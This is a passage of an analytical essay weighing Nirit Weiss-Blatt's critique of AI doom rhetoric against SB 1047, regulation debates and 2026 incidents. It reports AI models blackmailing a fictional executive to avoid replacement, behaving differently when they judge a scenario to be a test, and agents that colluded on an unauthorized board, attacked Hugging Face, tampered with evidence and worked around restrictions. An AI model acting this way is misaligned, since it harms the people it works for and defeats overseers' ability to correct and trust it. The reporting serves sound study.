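Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open-source work. He pointed to the $10 million threshold for modified versions and to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, called the bill "the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He accepted that it might block some releases, but said that any model it blocked should not be released.

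Weiss-Blatt had a reasonable case that SB 1047 could deter open releases, though only of models larger than any Meta had yet published. The bill's later wording made this less likely, because it required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee that nobody would misuse a copy.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Weiss-Blatt emphasized his call for workable rules based on evidence. But Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they will avoid catastrophic risks, as Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* describes.

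### Whether existing law already covers AI

In the documentary that Weiss-Blatt reviewed in April 2026, Leahy says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt called this false. She quoted Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying that "AI is covered by existing laws", and listed consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, employment, competition and several other areas of law.

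Her list is accurate, but Leahy was talking about development. Most of the laws she names apply when somebody uses AI, for example to deceive a customer or discriminate against a job applicant. A health inspector can close a sandwich shop's kitchen before anyone gets sick. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule on how developers test a model before release, and laws against fraud or discrimination do not usually require such testing.

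Two cases later in 2026 supported her claim better than her own examples did. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, using an old power to examine how developers work.

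California went further in November, when it sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Los Angeles Times reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The agents had broken in during an evaluation, so the state was challenging OpenAI's conduct during testing, not the sale of a finished product. The state argued that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which resembles an ordinary negligence claim.

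Neither case has shown that existing law is enough. The FTC was still investigating, and California had not yet proved its allegations. The state also sued four months after the attack. A lawsuit is of little use against the catastrophe Leahy fears, because it might leave nobody alive to file one. The threat of a lawsuit can still make developers more careful beforehand if they expect to lose.

By April 2026, Weiss-Blatt could also have given Leahy better answers than she did. California's SB 53 (2025) regulates developers directly and defines catastrophic risk to include a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of large models. Weiss-Blatt mentioned neither law in her rebuttal, although the EU act, which she had criticized for going too far, is good evidence that AI development is regulated.

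### Her allies and the critics who want stronger rules

Weiss-Blatt's policy views are closest to Thierer's. He favors "permissionless innovation", which R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to open models. It recommends regulating the deployment of a model in a product or service, but not the release of its parameters.

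This protects researchers who publish a model without knowing how others will use it. It works less well when the person misusing the model is anonymous or abroad, because the authorities may have nobody to hold responsible. Weiss-Blatt's 2022 call for guardrails on image generators had the same problem.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has credited her newsletter in his writing, also fought SB 1047. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he called the bill an attack on open source. After the veto, in *A victory for innovation and open source*, he named Yann LeCun among those instrumental in defeating the bill. LeCun and Ng have technical expertise that Weiss-Blatt lacks.

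Many AI ethics critics, who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, share her suspicion of extinction talk. The primer quotes two of these critics, Rumman Chowdhury and Emily Bender, to counter the companies' warnings. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, published its own "Taxonomy of AI Panic Facilitators" in July 2023 and said Weiss-Blatt had inspired it.

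But AlgorithmWatch campaigned for stronger protections in the EU AI Act, including limits on biometric surveillance. It worries that talk of future catastrophe lets companies avoid responsibility for what their systems do now. Weiss-Blatt worries more that the same talk will lead governments to overregulate. Both can be right about the rhetoric, so people who agree that the fear is exaggerated can still disagree about how strict the law should be.

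### The argument about China

Weiss-Blatt also argues restrictions in the West would not bind China. The primer criticizes proposals to move advanced AI research into a single government-run facility because their supporters never explain how they would persuade China to give up its own research. In her 2024 recap, she mocked Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, for hoping that American regulation might lead to standards China would accept. Her 2026 review contrasts Western filmmakers who give airtime to doomers with the Chinese Communist Party, which it describes as "racing ahead".

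This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, which would give up its lead and might not make anyone safer, but a weaker one to safety testing or disclosure, which take much less time. China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots, largely to control what they say. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement that recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. These steps make it harder to assume that China would refuse every common rule, though they do not show that it would accept a pause.

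The argument is strongest for open models. 1a3orn notes that an organization in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon 180B, a model above one of the proposed American limits, and doubts that an American law would have made any difference. If American companies stopped publishing their models, users could switch to Chinese ones, and American regulators would have less influence over how developers built them. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement before restricting open models in the United States, but competition with China does not make dangerous models safer.

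## 2025 and 2026: her response to new evidence, violence and public alarm

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. The experiment became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI systems may act against the people who run them. Weiss-Blatt thinks a documentary misled its viewers about the experiment.

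### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a simulation in which a model managed the email of an invented company. The researchers gave the model the main goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was dropping that goal, that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace the model with another system later that day, and that Johnson was having an affair. The model could send emails without asking anybody, and nobody told it to blackmail Johnson.

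The researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In a second version, they gave the model no goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities, which left only the threat of replacement. The table shows how often eight of the models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
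| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in a control version with neither a conflict nor a threat. In the first version, explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

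In April 2026, Weiss-Blatt reviewed the documentary *The AI Doc*, in which the director Daniel Roher asks whether anyone taught the model to do this and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research answers, "No, it learned to do that on its own." She called the answer misleading because the researchers had put strong pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before they got the result.

She is right about the setup. Anthropic's researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they removed harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that any successor would share Johnson's views. Anthropic concedes that placing the affair so close to the news of the shutdown may have encouraged the models to use it.

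The same prompts also worked on other companies' models, which counts against her argument. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that he was "shocked" to see them work on "every other frontier model too". That slightly overstates the result, since Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone until the researchers added something to the prompt, and then did so in 12% of runs. But six of the nine models from other companies blackmailed Johnson at least 67% of the time, and nobody had tuned the prompts for them. The hundreds of attempts therefore can't fully explain the blackmail, although every model faced the same lack of alternatives.

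A contrived test can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in use. That depends on how often models get into such a situation and how often they misbehave once in it. Anthropic measured only the second, for a situation it had built itself, and said it had seen no such behavior in real deployments. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests by arguing that they were never meant to show typical behavior. It suggests also measuring how long people need to make a model misbehave. This would be useful because a behavior that takes an expert weeks to produce is less worrying than one a user can set off by accident.

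The control runs cannot rule out rare misbehavior either. If a model blackmailed someone without provocation once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. A company that ran the model a million times would still get about 1,000 cases.

The artificial setup may also have made the models behave better. In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where its output described it as a test. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not drive its actions.

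Others besides Weiss-Blatt have criticized such experiments. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) compares AI safety researchers to doctoral students who have to find a statistically significant correlation or they have wasted their time. Safety researchers likewise need to find danger, and reporters like to cover it. That incentive probably affects which scenarios researchers try and publish, but it does not explain why GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 80 runs out of 100. Anthropic released the experiment's code so that skeptics could repeat the test.

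The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's researchers thought the behavior came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the film turned the model into HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, since the model may have been repeating a familiar plot. But someone who receives a blackmail email has the same problem regardless of where the model learned to write it.

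### Her review of *The AI Doc*

Roher, who made the film with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and in the film he asks prominent people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one. She objects that it puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". He did write one, but he has also written about AI risk for more than two decades. She also does not show where the evidence on extinction lies, which a charge of false balance requires. The median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys suggests that concern about extinction is not confined to a fringe.

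She is more convincing about how Roher treated his guests. The guests include critics of present harms, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and enthusiasts, such as Peter Diamandis, but the worst predictions come first and Roher rarely challenges those predictions. Several reviewers she quotes made the same complaint.

Weiss-Blatt also wanted the film to tell viewers more about the people in it. The film places Tristan Harris between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, although his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups that work on existential risk. It would also help viewers to know that Connor Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development.

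One of her background checks is unfair to Harris, however. She writes that he has argued against looking to AI for help with cancer, but in the 2023 interview she quotes, he says he would refuse a cure for his mother's cancer if it meant the world went extinct a year later. Nearly everyone would refuse that trade, whatever they think of AI in medicine.

### The review of 81 papers

Soon after the film, Weiss-Blatt found academic support for her view in *AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). She titled her newsletter article about it *The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday*, according to Reletter.

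The three researchers searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 articles on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and articles that did not fit their criteria, they had 81 left. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They looked at how each article defines AI, how it treats time and probability, and what social conditions it assumes.

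Bareis and colleagues found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and frequent descriptions of machines as if they were people. Many articles link loss of control to consciousness or sentience. One defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Few discuss who owns the infrastructure that AI runs on.

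This is good evidence that much of the journal literature is weak. It is much weaker evidence against existential risk itself, because Stuart Russell's argument for that risk does not require a conscious machine. The researchers also excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate the debate, so they may have missed the best arguments as well as the worst. They searched the literature about nine months before Anthropic published its blackmail experiment. They also write that existential risk scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, which supports confident dismissal no more than confident prediction.

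Their policy views are closer to AlgorithmWatch's than to Weiss-Blatt's, because they want regulators to pay more attention to present harms and the power of large technology companies.

### Can warnings of doom lead to violence?

Weiss-Blatt's most serious charge is that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize people. She made it at length in December 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat from Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group feared he might get a weapon and use it against people who work on AI. He then disappeared and was still missing when she wrote.

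She reasons that to someone who believes everyone is about to die, any act that might prevent it looks like a small sacrifice. Kirchner had come close to saying this in an October 2024 podcast, when he said that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". His co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote that if AI developers were treated with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". In December 2024, almost a year before the lockdown, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether the movement was creating "the next Unabomber".

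Stop AI expelled Kirchner and alerted the police and the large AI companies. The group wrote, "We disavow his actions in the strongest possible terms." John Sherman, whose podcast had hosted Kirchner, publicly begged him not to use violence and then deleted the episode, but Weiss-Blatt had saved a copy.

Broke-Ass Stuart's *Can Arson Turn Back Time* reports that San Francisco police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The fire burned the front gate. Moreno-Gama then allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Police booked him on suspicion of arson and attempted murder, among other offenses.

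Weiss-Blatt's article on the attack, *The Firebomber*, opens with a message that Moreno-Gama had posted four months earlier in the online forum of PauseAI, a separate group campaigning to pause AI development: "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." In 2024 she had written that both PauseAI and Stop AI declared themselves nonviolent and banned "even joking about violence". She called this necessary and asked for stronger condemnation. PauseAI already had its rule before the attack, so the rule shows what the group allowed but was not a response to the attack.

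Both cases support a limited version of her argument. Kirchner gave extinction as his reason for breaking the law, and Moreno-Gama's message suggests a similar urgency. But a great many people worry about AI and almost none attack anyone, so the belief is at most one cause among several. Kirchner's assault began as a quarrel over money, and Stop AI described his behavior as volatile. Her own article says Stop AI was a poor volunteer group without the rich donors who support much of the field, so the threat did not come from the people she accuses of making a business of panic.

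A true warning can also drive someone to violence. The danger of radicalization is a good reason not to exaggerate the odds or the urgency or call engineers murderers, but it isn't a reason for someone who honestly thinks the risk is 10% to keep quiet.

### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Weiss-Blatt often brings up Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes when she writes about extreme rhetoric. In a 2023 Time article, he proposed an international agreement to stop large training runs, and said that governments should be ready to use force against a rogue data center, even in a country outside the agreement. This differs from a firebombing by a private attacker, who answers to nobody, because a state enforcing a public agreement gives warning and can negotiate. Attacking one executive would also leave every other company free to continue.

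Her horror at the proposal is still understandable. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop such training, and a nuclear war would kill far more people than any lone attacker could.

She has not always described the idea fairly. She accurately quotes the sentence about destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", but in her review of *The AI Doc*, she wrote that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in their 2025 book that governments "must bomb labs suspected of developing AI". That leaves out the treaty and that force would be a last resort. It also implies that any AI lab could be a target, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

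Weiss-Blatt (2026) was more accurate that October in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, where she wrote that Yudkowsky wants "a globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium". To show how governments might check compliance, she cited a paper from his institute, MIRI, that catalogs 28 ways to verify such a ban, including polygraphs, sting operations, software that monitors employees, and checks on what users type into AI systems. She called the paper "a proposal for giving governments unprecedented oversight of private activity". Cataloging these methods does not mean recommending all of them, and inspectors could count chips without using polygraphs. Still, she is right to press supporters of a ban on how much surveillance they would accept.

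### Does the public care?

In early 2026, Weiss-Blatt wrote about the study *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* under the headline "The Public Isn’t Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". She argued that years of talk about human extinction had failed to resonate with the public, and that the people behind it were changing their message.

Polling later that year contradicts the first of the headline's two claims. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The poll came after a summer of alarming news, so opinion may have changed since she wrote.

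The second claim may well be right, because telling a pollster that you are concerned takes less effort than going to a meeting or changing your vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In a later survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. This fits the idea that people are more likely to act over their bills than over a threat to the species.

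In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views, while a similar post announcing a resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

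Lichtenberg suggests that this was partly an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This explains how a panic might spread better than Weiss-Blatt's emphasis on money does, because a cascade can happen without anyone profiting. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

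An experiment at the University of Zurich tested her older claim that talk of extinction distracts people from real harms. Participants who read about existential threats became more afraid of them, but they remained more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The result concerns individual readers' worries, and talk of extinction could still take up the limited time that lawmakers and editors have for other subjects.

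### The 2026 incidents

The hardest new evidence for Weiss-Blatt to explain is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

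Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, call the attack the most severe case so far of AI acting against its developers' intentions. They add that agents tampered with evidence and that OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice what was happening on its own computers. A United Nations scientific panel that also studied the incident found that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous goals of their own and try to hide what they did (Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*).

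Weiss-Blatt's objection to the blackmail study does not apply here. OpenAI had set up a hacking test, so the agents' ability to hack is unsurprising, but nobody had spent hundreds of prompts trying to make them attack another company. The case also resembles the one in Russell's argument, in which a system does harm because doing so helps it achieve an ordinary goal.

The incident does not give a reliable rate of misbehavior. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that month, so those that joined were a small share. The 700 attackers had also read one another's messages, so they can't be counted as independent cases. A break-in also falls far short of human extinction. It is reasonable to blame much of the incident on poor security, and better monitoring might have stopped it early.

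In October 2026 Anthropic described smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, though not during ordinary customer use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In 2025 the company had said it knew of no such behavior outside simulations.

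Weiss-Blatt is not known to have commented on Claude's actions. In her October essay, she mentions the Hugging Face hack only as one of two events that sent attention to AI doom "into overdrive" and does not discuss what the agents did.

The essay does show that she takes AI-assisted hacking seriously, which had been an open question. It opens with two critical flaws that security experts had found, with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. She writes that criminals might have found them first, and that AI "presents clear and present dangers" as well as new defenses. She contrasts ordinary cybercrime with "sentient computers spontaneously deciding to eradicate humanity". The attack on Hugging Face fits neither description, because it was a real cyberattack that no person had ordered, and the agents that carried it out did not have to be sentient or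 want anyone dead.
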